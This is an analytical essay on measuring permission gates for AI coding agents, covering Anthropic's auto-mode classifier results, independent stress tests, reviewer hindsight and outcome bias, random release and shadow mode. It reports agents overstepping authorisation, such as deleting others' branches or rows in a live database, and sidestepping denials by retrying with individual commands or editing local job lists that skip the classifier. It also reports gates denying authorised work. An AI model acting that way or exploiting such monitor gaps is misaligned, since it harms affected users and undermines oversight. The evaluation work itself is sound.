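Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that they can push back but seldom do so on prompts. Most prompts are harmless, however, so a low rejection rate may be correct. Anthropic also had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and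 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The sessions came from people doing their own work, but these users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and the safety systems may flag different kinds of session in each mode.

Because the test used clearly dangerous commands, its result for people is, if anything, more convincing, but its result for the classifier is less so. People who miss a blatant command would probably miss a subtle one. The classifier does best when the danger is visible in the text. As an example of hidden danger, Wu and colleagues describe a compiled deployment tool that also overwrites a source file. The user had requested exactly that command, and auto mode allowed it. A command swapped in by the vendor also probably had little to do with the tester's task, so the classifier would not have had to decide whether the user had consented. In March, it got that judgement wrong in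 most of the real misses that Anthropic examined.

Finally, Anthropic sells the gate that performed best, and its announcement doesn't include a list of the commands or the number of different ones the vendor used. If the vendor reused a few dozen, the 1,053 trials provide much less evidence about the classifier than they seem to. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still let 11% of the commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files.

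A favourable choice of commands could easily have inflated the classifier's 89%, but it is less likely to explain why people scored only 13.6% on commands meant to look dangerous. The study is therefore better evidence that habitual approval works badly than that the classifier works well. It also provides little evidence about careful review. Anthropic wrote in its March post that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

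### An independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April with 128 prompts whose limits were easy to overstep. The prompts fell into four families: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. They varied in how specific they were, how many targets they covered and how much damage a mistake could do.

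A fixed rule determined in advance which actions were authorised. For example, a request to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" authorised cancelling only jobs that had that ticket number, belonged to that user and were in the queue the user had named. There were also other jobs with very similar names. The agent worked in a sandbox with imitation command-line tools and attempted 253 actions that changed something. A language model compared each action with the answer key, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 randomly chosen actions.

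| | Unauthorised actions approved | Authorised actions denied |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 actions the classifier judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits it never saw | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

In March, Anthropic had reported 17% wrong approvals and 0.4% wrong denials for a classifier running on the same model. Ji and colleagues say their rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, and the gap has several causes.

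The file edits account for part of the gap. Auto mode lets edits inside the project skip the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the file where the test environment stored its list of jobs or objects. On a real cluster, editing a local list would not normally cancel anyone's job. Such edits matter more in projects that keep the settings of live systems in local files. But leaving out the edits lowers the miss rate only from 81% to 70%, so most of the gap has another cause.

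The cause is mainly that the cases are difficult. Of the actions it judged, the classifier denied 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so its denials barely distinguished between them. Making it stricter or more lenient would not help much. It often can't tell whose job a command would cancel because it doesn't see the results of the agent's lookups. Ji and colleagues noticed that it rarely flagged a precise command to delete one branch belonging to somebody else, but did flag commands that deleted several remote branches at once. It seemed to react more to the size of an action than to whether the user had authorised it.

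The harmless actions differed too. Anthropic's were ordinary tool calls, most presumably routine. Many in the stress test restarted live services, which looks risky even when the user has asked for it. When the gate denied a restart, the agent tried again with individual commands, and each further denial counted as another error.

Anthropic's 17% miss rate is based on 52 real cases, of which the classifier missed about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier may be worse at catching that kind.

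### A test score depends on who chose the cases

Sharma and colleagues also tested auto mode. It approved 30% of the calls that a task didn't need, when an irreversible payment is weighted 27 times as heavily as a harmless read. It denied only four to eight of 316 calls that the agent was entitled to make for its tasks. The unneeded calls include some that few users would object to, such as checking the account balance while updating the rent, so the 30% is not a rate of dangerous approvals. Together with the other results, these figures show how much one product's scores can vary.

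| Cases put to auto mode | Wrongly approved | Wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data (Anthropic, March) | 5.7% | – |
| 1,053 prompts with clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic, August) | 11% | – |
| 52 real cases of overreach and 10,000 real calls (Anthropic, March) | 17% | 0.4% |
| Calls that a task did not need (Sharma and colleagues, September) | 30%, weighted by harm | 1.3–2.5% |
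| Ambiguous requests, file edits left out (Ji and colleagues, April) | 70% | 32% |

The classifier changed between some of these tests, but the choice of cases probably explains much more of the spread. The main weakness of planted cases is that they measure a gate's performance only on those cases. Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, is not the miss rate on real traffic.

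The weakness is easy to express in symbols. Let wₖ be the share of real dangerous actions that are of kind k, and mₖ the rate at which the gate wrongly approves that kind. The overall rate of wrong approvals is

M = Σ wₖ mₖ.

A good test measures each mₖ. But the tester chooses the mix of cases, which can be very different from the real wₖ. Suppose there are only two kinds of dangerous command, and the gate misses 11% of the clear ones and 70% of the ambiguous ones. If 90% of the real dangerous commands are clear, the gate misses 17% overall. If half are clear, it misses about 40%, and if only 10% are clear, it misses 64%.

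### Connecting the tests to real traffic

An operator can combine planted cases with the gate's denials to estimate the real mix of clear and ambiguous commands that should be stopped. The planted cases show what share of each kind the gate catches, and the log shows how many of each it caught. For example, reviewers might go through a month of denials and find 80 that correctly stopped clear commands and 30 that correctly stopped ambiguous ones.

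| | Clear | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Right denials in the log | 80 | 30 |
| Share caught in tests | 89% | 30% |
| Estimated number in real traffic | 80/0.89 ≈ 90 | 30/0.30 = 100 |
| Estimated wrong approvals | 10 | 70 |

The gate would have missed about 80 of 190 dangerous actions, or 42%, although most of its correct denials were of clear commands. This estimate uses the same weighting that statisticians use for random release, except that the probability of catching an action comes from a test. It also has the same limitation. The gate denies none of the file edits that skip the classifier, so the log contains no denied edits to weight up, and the operator has to look for dangerous ones directly.

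The estimate also assumes that the gate catches planted and real actions of the same kind equally often. This is more plausible if the tester copies the record of a real session up to some moment and then substitutes one action. Evans and colleagues similarly used real mammograms in a real workload. Each dangerous case needs a harmless counterpart, like the twins in the earlier sandbox experiment, and the planted action must never run, whatever the gate decides.

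Small details of the set-up can change the result. Sharma and colleagues had to use the agent's standing instructions to make it propose each test call. When they put the same request in the user's message, auto mode approved every call, presumably because the user now seemed to have asked for it. Repeating an identical test also changed about one verdict in 20, so a single run is not enough to detect a small difference between gates.

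Testers can check whether planted actions are realistic by mixing them with real ones and asking experienced reviewers to pick out the fakes. They can also compare the gate's denial rate on harmless planted actions with its rate on harmless real ones, which are plentiful. If the gate denies 32% of the harmless planted actions but 0.4% of the harmless real ones, the planted cases are much harder. They may still suit a stress test, but the resulting error rates can't be used to estimate the gate's error rates in everyday use.

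Even a realistic test of single actions may not show how much harm a gate prevents over a whole run. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested models as gates for agents that operate a desktop computer. The best model classified 79.9% of 324 labelled actions correctly, though it did much worse on actions from tasks with a tempting unsafe shortcut. When it supervised an agent through 45 such tasks, the agent finished 15 of them unsafely, compared with 17 without the gate.

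## Does knowing the outcome help or distort the verdict?

People who judge a real decision, rather than a planted one, often know its outcome. Incident reviewers try to ignore the outcome when they grade the decision, because the approver couldn't have known it, but statisticians base their estimates on outcomes.

Much of this disagreement goes away if each side keeps to its own question. Reviewers need outcomes to measure an error rate over thousands of decisions, but not to check whether an approver read the command. The hard case is when a reviewer has to grade a single decision and already knows how it turned out.

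### Two ways an outcome can mislead

Suppose the gate approves the deletion of the old remote branches. The branches might turn out to be unused, or a colleague might lose three weeks of work. The request, the command and everything the approver saw are the same in both cases.

Hindsight bias means overestimating how foreseeable an outcome was once you know it. A reviewer who would have put the chance of a loss at 10% puts it at 30% after hearing that the colleague lost work. Outcome bias means rating a decision differently depending on how it turned out, even though the decider had the same information. A reviewer with this bias may agree that the chance was 10% in both versions and still call the approval careless only in the version where the colleague lost work.

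The two need different remedies. A forecast the approver wrote down at the time can correct the 30%, but it doesn't stop a reviewer who accepts the 10% from marking the approver down anyway.

### Hindsight: "they should have seen it coming"

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper reprinted in 2003, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students 150-word accounts of real but unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, each with four possible endings. Some students read only the account, while others also read a sentence presenting one ending as true, though for most of them it was false. All of them then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the account. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Reporting an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24 such comparisons,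 by 10.8 percentage points on average. The odds shifted most for endings that had seemed unlikely, which is a concern for gates because serious damage is rare.

Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still rated the ending they had been told as 9.2 points more likely. Others had to guess what students who didn't know the ending had answered, which is close to an incident reviewer's job, and their guesses were 8.7 points higher for that ending.

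Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The account mentions that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read no ending rated this fact's relevance 4.3 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the British won rated it 5.8. Similarly, someone who reads Grigorev's session log today will notice the line where the agent unpacks the archive, even though it was one of many lines that evening.

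Later research mostly supports the effect. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, cites two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. One covered 122 studies and found that the bias occurs under some conditions. The other covered 95 and identified what makes it stronger or weaker. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of attempts to repeat the 1975 study, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations in 890 people, but Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) found no effect. These two failures don't outweigh the larger literature, but they are a reason not to assume that every reviewer is off by ten points.

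Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested a decision much like approving or denying an agent's action. They had 76 Stanford students hear evidence about a city that could pay $100,000 a year to keep an operator at a drawbridge through the winter. Without one, ice and debris might lodge under the bridge and cause a flood, doing about $1 million in damage. The operator is therefore worth the cost if the yearly chance of a flood is above 10%. One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before anything had happened. The rest heard it at a trial, after the city had gone without the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The researchers told the trial group to judge by the information available when the city decided.

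At the hearing, 24% of the students wanted to hire the operator. At the ordinary trial, 58% held the city liable for not hiring one. Most students at the trial therefore blamed the city for a decision that most students at the hearing, before the flood, would have made. Hindsight may not account for the whole gap, because the groups had only about 25 students each and people are more inclined to assign blame at a trial than at a planning meeting. But the trial groups also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, which is consistent with hindsight bias.

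### Outcome bias: same odds, different grade

To isolate outcome bias, an experimenter has to keep the odds the same while varying the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. Twenty students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Seven of the eight students asked afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too.

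Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a death (0.96). Most of the others thought that outcomes should count. An operator therefore can't assume that recruited reviewers will agree to disregard outcomes, or that those who agree will be able to do it.

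Outcomes also affect whom people trust. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students read about a classmate who twice picked a deck of cards for them both. Each time, they would both win $20 if the next card was red. After two wins, 18 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, five became more willing and 20 became less willing. An operator could likewise come to trust a gate because of a lucky month.

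Experts also judge the same care more harshly when the outcome is worse. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, with the same care but a permanent injury instead of a temporary one, or the reverse. Making the injury permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and making it temporary raised the share by 28. The study doesn't show whether the anaesthetists thought a permanent injury was easier to foresee or simply rated more harshly because of it. Either bias would be a problem for someone grading an approver, because whether a deleted branch held an afternoon's work or three weeks' is mostly luck.

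### When a bad result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey told their raters that the decider had no information beyond what was on the page, so the outcome gave no further evidence about the quality of the decision. Real reviewers rarely have that guarantee. Baron and Hershey accept that without it, an outcome can be fair evidence of what the decider knew, especially if the decider has reason to hide that knowledge. Careless decisions have bad outcomes more often than careful ones, so a bad outcome is some evidence of carelessness.

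*Hindsight Evidence* defends this use of outcomes in court. It describes a police officer who shot a driver and said the man had reached quickly into his coat, as if for a weapon. The driver was unarmed. Most of the appeal judges ruled that this was irrelevant, because the officer couldn't have known it when he fired. The dissenters replied that it helps a jury decide what movement the driver made and whether to believe the officer. Similarly, an approver may say he looked through the old branches and saw nothing worth keeping. If those branches held three weeks of unmerged work, a reviewer has some reason to doubt that he looked.

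How much should one loss change the reviewer's mind? Suppose approvers checked the branches before 700 of 1,000 approved deletions, but the log doesn't show which ones. Suppose also that somebody loses work after 2% of the checked deletions and 10% of the other 300.

| | Approver checked | Approver didn't check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work lost | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| Nothing lost | 686 | 270 | 956 |
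| All approvals | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Before learning how a particular deletion ended, the reviewer should think it 30% likely that nobody checked. After a loss, the figure is 30 out of 44, or 68%. After an uneventful deletion it is 270 out of 956, or 28%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after the outcome = odds before × (chance of this outcome if nobody checked ÷ chance of it if somebody did).

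The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For a loss it is 10% ÷ 2% = 5, which turns odds of 3 to 7 into 15 to 7.

In this example, a reviewer therefore has reason to change their mind a lot after a loss, but almost none to change it after a deletion that went well. Yet a reviewer who condemned every approval that ended in a loss would be unfair to 14 of the 44 approvers, and would miss 270 of the 300 careless approvals because no loss followed them. Compared with calling every approval sound, condemning the 44 gets 30 more grades right and 14 more wrong, a net gain of 16 in 1,000 that reviewers' bias could easily erase.

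The likelihood ratio also depends on how much checking helps. If checking reduces losses only from 6% to 5%, the ratio is 1.2, and a loss raises the reviewer's 30% to just 34%. If the log records whether the approver opened the list of branches, the reviewer doesn't need the outcome to settle that point. The more complete the record, the less the outcome should count in the grade. When a model approves or denies the actions, the operator can store its entire input, so the outcome can reveal little hidden information.

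Another proper use of outcomes is to estimate how dangerous a kind of action is. If an operator has seen 2 losses in 40 remote deletions, one more loss raises the estimated rate from 5% to 7.3% (3 in 41), and one more uneventful deletion lowers it to 4.9%. A higher rate is a good reason to change the policy for the next request, but not to mark down an approver who had only the 5% estimate to go on.

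### Are models better at ignoring the ending?

An operator with thousands of decisions to review will probably give most of them to a language model. The evidence on whether models have hindsight bias is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports that Malberg and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and that Matsuura and colleagues (2026) saw shifts consistent with hindsight bias when models compared clinical timelines.

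Jhang's own experiment, preregistered in October 2026, used 90 everyday situations. Jhang asked each model to estimate how likely an outcome was from the situation alone. In a separate conversation, Jhang told the model that the outcome had happened and asked it to ignore this and make the same estimate. Estimates by Fischhoff's students rose by about nine points in a similar task, while those by GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash fell slightly.

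The models may have been overcorrecting, but Jhang doesn't identify a cause. Jhang had planned to test for a rise, so the fall is a side finding. When Jhang removed the instruction to ignore the outcome, estimates rose by 3.9 points for Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.9 for Gemini Flash at its higher setting. Those increases are measured from the lowered estimates, so they don't show that either model ended up above its original forecast. They do suggest that the instruction, which hardly helps people, has some effect on at least two models.

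Jhang's experiment involves predicting everyday events rather than grading decisions, and it doesn't test for outcome bias. In research on model judges, the closest thing to outcome bias is a flaw that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased* (2026) calls "fallacy oversight". A judge with this flaw overlooks faulty reasoning because the final result is correct. Such a reviewer would pass an approver who never checked the branches, as long as nobody lost anything.

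Models have one practical advantage over human reviewers. An operator can delete the outcome from the input and start a fresh conversation, but a colleague who has already heard about the lost branch can't forget it.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Telling people to disregard the outcome is easy but does very little. Kamin and Rachlinski had the judge warn one of their trial groups that hindsight is always 20/20 and ask them to think of other ways events could have gone. In that group, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% without the warning. In earlier studies they review, urging people to try harder or rewarding them for unbiased answers worked no better.

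Asking people to consider other outcomes has reduced hindsight bias more when they had to produce the arguments themselves. In the studies that reduced the bias, participants stated reasons why things might have turned out differently, or listed facts that supported other outcomes. Kamin and Rachlinski only asked their jurors to think about other outcomes, and they suspect that this is why their attempt failed. A reviewer of the lost branch could be required to write down, before grading, why the deletion might well have been harmless, for example because nobody had touched the branches for a year or because the ticket described them as finished. When Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed the research, no known technique of this kind removed the bias completely.

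Sezer and colleagues (2016), cited by Aiyer and colleagues, reduced outcome bias by drawing attention to the decision-makers' intentions before asking for a rating. This is a reason to put the approver's explanation at the top of the file.

The reason to record a forecast at the time of the call is that people misremember their forecasts. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When later asked to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. A stored forecast stays the same, and a model acting as the gate can produce one with every verdict. The Nixon study doesn't show whether reviewers grade more fairly when they see the original forecast. The forecast may also be worthless. Someone who clicks "approve"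 by reflex would enter 1% every time, and an operator would discover this only by comparing many forecasts with what happened.

Of these remedies, only hiding the outcome can remove both biases entirely. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors rule on negligence before they hear the outcome. They point out that jurors will guess there was an accident, since otherwise there would be no trial. Gate reviewers will also guess that something went wrong, because reviews usually follow harm.

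Mixing in harmless cases keeps reviewers from assuming that a case went wrong just because they were asked to review it. If a stack contains 5 approvals that ended in a loss and 45 that didn't, a reviewer knows only that each one has a 10% chance of having gone wrong. Whoever prepares the stack has to cut off every log at the moment of the decision and remove giveaways such as an incident number.

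Harmless cases may also help when the outcomes are visible. Baron and Hershey's students rated both versions of the heart case, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. The gap between the two versions' ratings of the doctor's decision was 0.90 points, compared with 1.36 among Aiyer and colleagues' participants, who each saw only one version. The people and settings also differed, so this is weak evidence.

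Hiding the outcome also discards evidence that the reviewer could fairly use. An operator can get a blind grade and still use that evidence by asking for two grades. The reviewer first grades the decision without knowing the outcome, then learns it and may change the grade, but only by writing down what the outcome reveals about the information the approver had. "He can't have opened the list" would be an acceptable reason, but "Somebody lost three weeks of work" would not.

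### Denials, where the reviewer imagines the outcome

A denied action has no outcome to hide from the reviewer, who has to imagine what would have happened. That imagined outcome can influence the grade much as a real one would.

Baron and Hershey tested something close to this with gambles. In one, a man turns down an 80% chance of $300 and takes a certain $200 instead. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice at 15.1 when they learned the gamble would have paid nothing, and at 9.3 when they learned it would have paid $300. Across four such gambles, the outcome of the option not taken changed ratings by about 5 points, roughly half the effect of an outcome the person actually got.

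Denying an action is like taking the certain $200. The denial seems wise if the reviewer imagines a colleague discovering that the branch is gone, and overcautious if the reviewer imagines many unused branches. Anthropic's story about the training jobs encourages the first judgment.

Replay can make this problem worse because reviewers who have seen it judge the denial knowing a result, as people did with Baron and Hershey's gambles. Reviewers should therefore grade whether the denial was sound before they see the replay. If there is no replay, they can at least write down a harmless ending and a harmful one, with a probability for each, so that they don't consider only the most vivid ending.

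### An experiment on gate reviewers

None of these experiments used people or models who review approval gates, and most can show only that knowing the outcome changes verdicts. Testing whether it makes them more accurate requires decisions whose quality is already known.

One way to get them is to build two approvers from the same model. One can look up which branches hold unmerged work, and the other sees only the request and the command. Both rule on several hundred deletion requests in copies of real repositories, and the experimenter runs every deletion in the copy to see what it destroys. Human and model reviewers then receive single approvals without learning which approver made them. The experimenter randomly assigns each reviewer to see no outcome, to see it from the start, or to see it only after giving a blind grade. Each reviewer estimates how likely a loss looked at the time,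 grades the decision, and guesses whether the approver had checked.

If reviewers who see outcomes guess correctly more often than the blind group, then outcomes help. If they do worse, the biases outweigh the evidence. Another group should get the full record of what the approver saw and the true odds of a loss. For them the outcome adds no information about the decision, so any effect it has on their grades is outcome bias. Comparing risk estimates made with and without the outcome would measure hindsight bias separately, as long as those reviewers aren't given the odds.

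The experiment would need about 40 independent gradings in each group to detect a swing as large as the anaesthetists' 30 points, and about 350 in each to detect a 10-point swing. The same design works for denials, with some reviewers seeing the result of the replay and others not.

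## Can doubtful actions be let through in order to learn?

An experiment on reviewers can run actions in copied repositories to see what they do. Real denials also include emails to customers and changes to live services, which can't be copied, and letting such an action run is the only sure way to learn what it would have done. Random release lets a few denied actions through and uses their outcomes to estimate what the rest would have done, as in Stripe's fraud checks. This is harder to defend with an AI agent, because the operator would be running commands that its own gate had blocked as too dangerous.

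### What an operator loses by never releasing anything

Without releases, the operator can't tell from the log that a denial was wrong, and the figures the operator sees may improve as the gate gets worse. Suppose a gate approves 1,000 actions and 5 of them do harm. The operator tightens it, and it now denies 200 of those actions, including 3 of the harmful ones. Harm among approvals falls from 0.5% to 0.25% (2 in 800), but the 197 harmless actions it now denies aren't recorded as errors. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* describes a similar problem, in which training a rule to look fair among the people it accepts can hide its unfairness to the people it rejects.

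Wrong denials can accumulate quickly. In one test in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, adding a second safety model, Safeguard, behind Qwen3.5-27B removed one wrong approval but blocked 171 properly authorised requests. The benchmark's answer key showed that those denials were wrong, but an operator of a working system, who has no such key, might well count them as dangers averted.

Lending provides a real example of random release. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data on 1,967 loans that a lender approved at random. These borrowers failed to repay 1.7 times as often as those the lender had approved in the normal way. The random group included people the lender would have accepted anyway, so the ones it would have refused must have failed to repay even more often. The random approvals showed that the lender's usual refusals were, on the whole,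 screening out riskier borrowers.

Researchers often guess how refused applicants would have behaved, then test the guesses on accepted applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues checked both the guesses and the test against the random loans, and found that the test is misleading and the guesses help only modestly. Few researchers have had such data, and the paper names only one earlier series of studies that did.

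### Somebody else may pay for the lesson

A lender that makes a bad loan loses its own money, but when an operator lets a deletion command through, a colleague who never agreed to take part in an experiment may lose three weeks of work. *AgentBetta* (2026), a design for an agent that learns which tools and permissions it can do without, rules out repeating irreversible or harmful actions in the real world solely as an experiment.

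In the earlier 1-in-1,000 example, the gate denies 483 of 100,000 actions, 83 of them dangerous, and wrongly approves another 17 dangerous ones. Releasing 5% of the denied actions would let about 24 more run, about four of them dangerous. The number of dangerous actions that run would rise from 17 to about 21, an increase of about a quarter.

Supporters can reply that the operator already accepts those 17, and that five-sixths of the denials stop nothing dangerous. But each denied action that is released has a 17% chance of being dangerous, compared with about 0.017% for an ordinary approval. The operator would knowingly be letting through actions that are a thousand times riskier than usual.

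Releasing doubtful actions at random also means that an agent may get a command through by retrying. If each attempt has a separate 5% chance of release, a command submitted 14 times will more likely than not get through. An operator can prevent this by making one random draw per run and applying the result to every attempt, but that won't stop an attacker who can start new runs.

The disagreement depends mostly on who bears the loss and whether anyone can reverse it. There is a good case for letting the action through when the loss is small and falls on the operator, but better statistics are a weak justification for causing a stranger permanent loss.

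### Releasing only some kinds of action

Most options between these positions are ways to make it less dangerous to let a doubtful action through. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes gates that sort actions by whether someone can undo them and by how much damage a mistake would do. An operator could let through only the doubtful actions that can be undone and would do little damage if they were mistakes.

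A backstop can move an action into that group. If the server saves a hidden copy of every old branch before deleting it, an engineer can restore any branch that a colleague still wants, and the colleague loses perhaps an hour. The operator learns whether anyone wanted the work, which a replay can't show. However, some actions are harder to reverse than they look. Reading a customer's private file changes nothing on the disk, but nobody can undo the disclosure.

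Another option is to release only actions that score just above the gate's threshold. These are the actions a small change to the threshold would affect, so their outcomes help an operator decide whether to move it. They provide no evidence about the highest-scoring actions, because those are never released.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer on which agents run, uses a very cautious version of this approach. It allows live trials only for a fixed list of low-risk operations, such as reading data or comparing two versions of it. The system issues a single-use permission that soon expires, and only after every other check has passed. A model that assesses the request can block the trial but can't approve it. Few people would object to such trials, but the operator would learn very little from them about deletions or force-pushes.

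### Shadow mode, where everything runs

A gate in shadow mode records its verdicts without enforcing them, which is in effect random release at a rate of 100%. Every action runs, so each one the gate would have denied has an outcome, and an operator can count the wrong denials directly.

Letting doubtful actions through a new gate may add no harm, because the same actions would have run without the gate. Website operators test firewalls in this way. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, sells a firewall whose rules can count the requests they match instead of blocking them. AWS advises customers to try new rules first in a test environment and then in count mode on real traffic.

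Switching an existing gate to shadow mode removes its protection. AWS's *Testing and tuning* suggests count mode as a temporary fix when a rule blocks legitimate requests, but warns that it lets in the attacks the rule used to stop. An operator can avoid this by leaving the old gate in force and running the new one in shadow mode beside it. The operator then sees outcomes only for actions the old gate approved, and so can test a stricter gate but not a looser one. *AGENT-RISK* therefore recommends keeping logs from the most permissive gate that is still safe.

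Shadow counts can also overstate how many denials enforcement would produce. According to AWS, count mode usually produces more matches than real enforcement, because a blocking rule ends the inspection of a request while a counting rule lets later rules match it too. Similarly, a shadow log might record ten denials when an agent makes ten similar deletions in one run. If the gate had actually denied the first, the agent might have stopped to ask and never attempted the other nine.

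The error can go the other way too, because an agent that meets a real denial may try something worse, and a log without denials doesn't show this. An agent may also behave differently because it knows about the gate. When Zhao and colleagues announced a gate in the agent's prompt, 181 of 400 runs ended in an abort, more than predicted from their logs of runs without the announcement. Researchers have only recently begun to study this problem together with missing outcomes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* does so for rules that change people's behaviour and leave the outcomes of rejected people unobserved. Shadow mode is good at finding wrong denials of single actions, but an operator who wants to know how many tasks will fail under the gate has to enforce it somewhere.

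### Learning from approvers who differ

Sometimes people already disagree about what to approve, so nobody has to let doubtful actions through on purpose to learn from them. If a lenient approver and a strict one receive similar cases, the lenient one will approve some actions that the strict one would have denied, and we can see how those actions turned out.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues turned this into a method called contraction in *The Selective Labels Problem* and tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. Applied to gates, it has five steps:

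1. Choose approvers who received the same number of cases, assigned to them at random or nearly so.
2. Take the approvals of the most lenient one, whose outcomes are all on record.
3. Have the new rule rank these approvals by risk.
4. Remove the riskiest until the number left equals the number that a stricter approver allowed.
5. Count the harm among those left and compare it with the harm among the stricter approver's own approvals.

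Suppose two approvers each receive 1,000 requests to delete branches.

| | Approved | Harmful among the approved |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient approver | 900 | 27 |
| Strict approver | 800 | 20 |
| New rule, after removing 100 of the lenient approver's approvals | 800 | 12 |

The new rule removes 100 of the 900 approvals, including 15 of the 27 harmful ones. It would therefore allow as many deletions as the strict approver, with 12 losses instead of 20. This calculation doesn't require guessing what a denied action would have done.

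The method can only make a gate stricter. It starts from what the most lenient approver allowed, so it can't test a rule that would approve more than 90% of requests, or one that would approve many of the 100 requests that approver denied. Mathioudakis, in *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels*, considers it a major drawback that the method needs data from deciders at each level of leniency. With few approvers, or few cases for the most lenient one, the comparison becomes impossible or very noisy.

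### The New York bail study

The best-known use of this idea is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). It studied roughly 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, whom a judge had to either jail or release before trial. An algorithm predicted what each defendant would do if released. Because no one could observe what jailed defendants would have done, the study used the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release more people than others.

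In a policy simulation, following the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the researchers report that the policy could also reduce racial disparities.

These are upper figures from a simulation, and a policy that frees people whom judges had jailed needs an estimate of what those people would have done if released, which contraction alone can't supply. Judges may also care about things that the algorithm doesn't predict, so Kleinberg and colleagues checked violent crime and race separately. Likewise, a strict approver may deny a deletion to keep an audit trail, and would look overcautious if the data covered only lost work.

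Later work supports the broad finding that many judges misjudge risk. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News. Neither study shows how people who approve an agent's commands compare with a model, but together they show that differences between decision-makers can reveal errors that no single decision-maker's record would.

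### Do the cases arrive as if at random?

A court may assign cases to judges by rota, but a permission prompt usually goes to whoever started the agent, so the database team's approver sees database commands and the web team's approver sees edits to pages. If the database team's approver approves less often, the reason may only be that database commands are more dangerous.

An operator can test for this by comparing the cases each approver received, before looking at any verdicts. The mix of commands, projects, users and times of day should differ only by chance. If about a third of the requests are remote deletions and each approver got 1,000 requests, it would be suspicious if their shares of remote deletions differed by more than about four percentage points. Passing the test is reassuring but not conclusive, since the cases may still differ in something nobody recorded.

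Comparing versions of an automated gate raises a similar problem. If one version replaced another in June, the agent and its tasks probably changed as well. It is better to run both versions in the same weeks and assign each session to one of them at random. This still experiments on real actions, but it is much less risky than releasing actions at random, because every action goes through a gate that the operator considers good enough to use. The operator learns more when the versions' decisions differ more, and learns nothing about force-pushes if both versions deny all of them.

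Comparing the two approvers in the example also gives a rough estimate of how many denials were wrong. The lenient approver allowed 100 more deletions and had 7 more losses. If it allowed everything the strict one would have, then 7% of the extra deletions were harmful. The strict approver would then have been wrong to deny the other 93, provided the user had authorised them.

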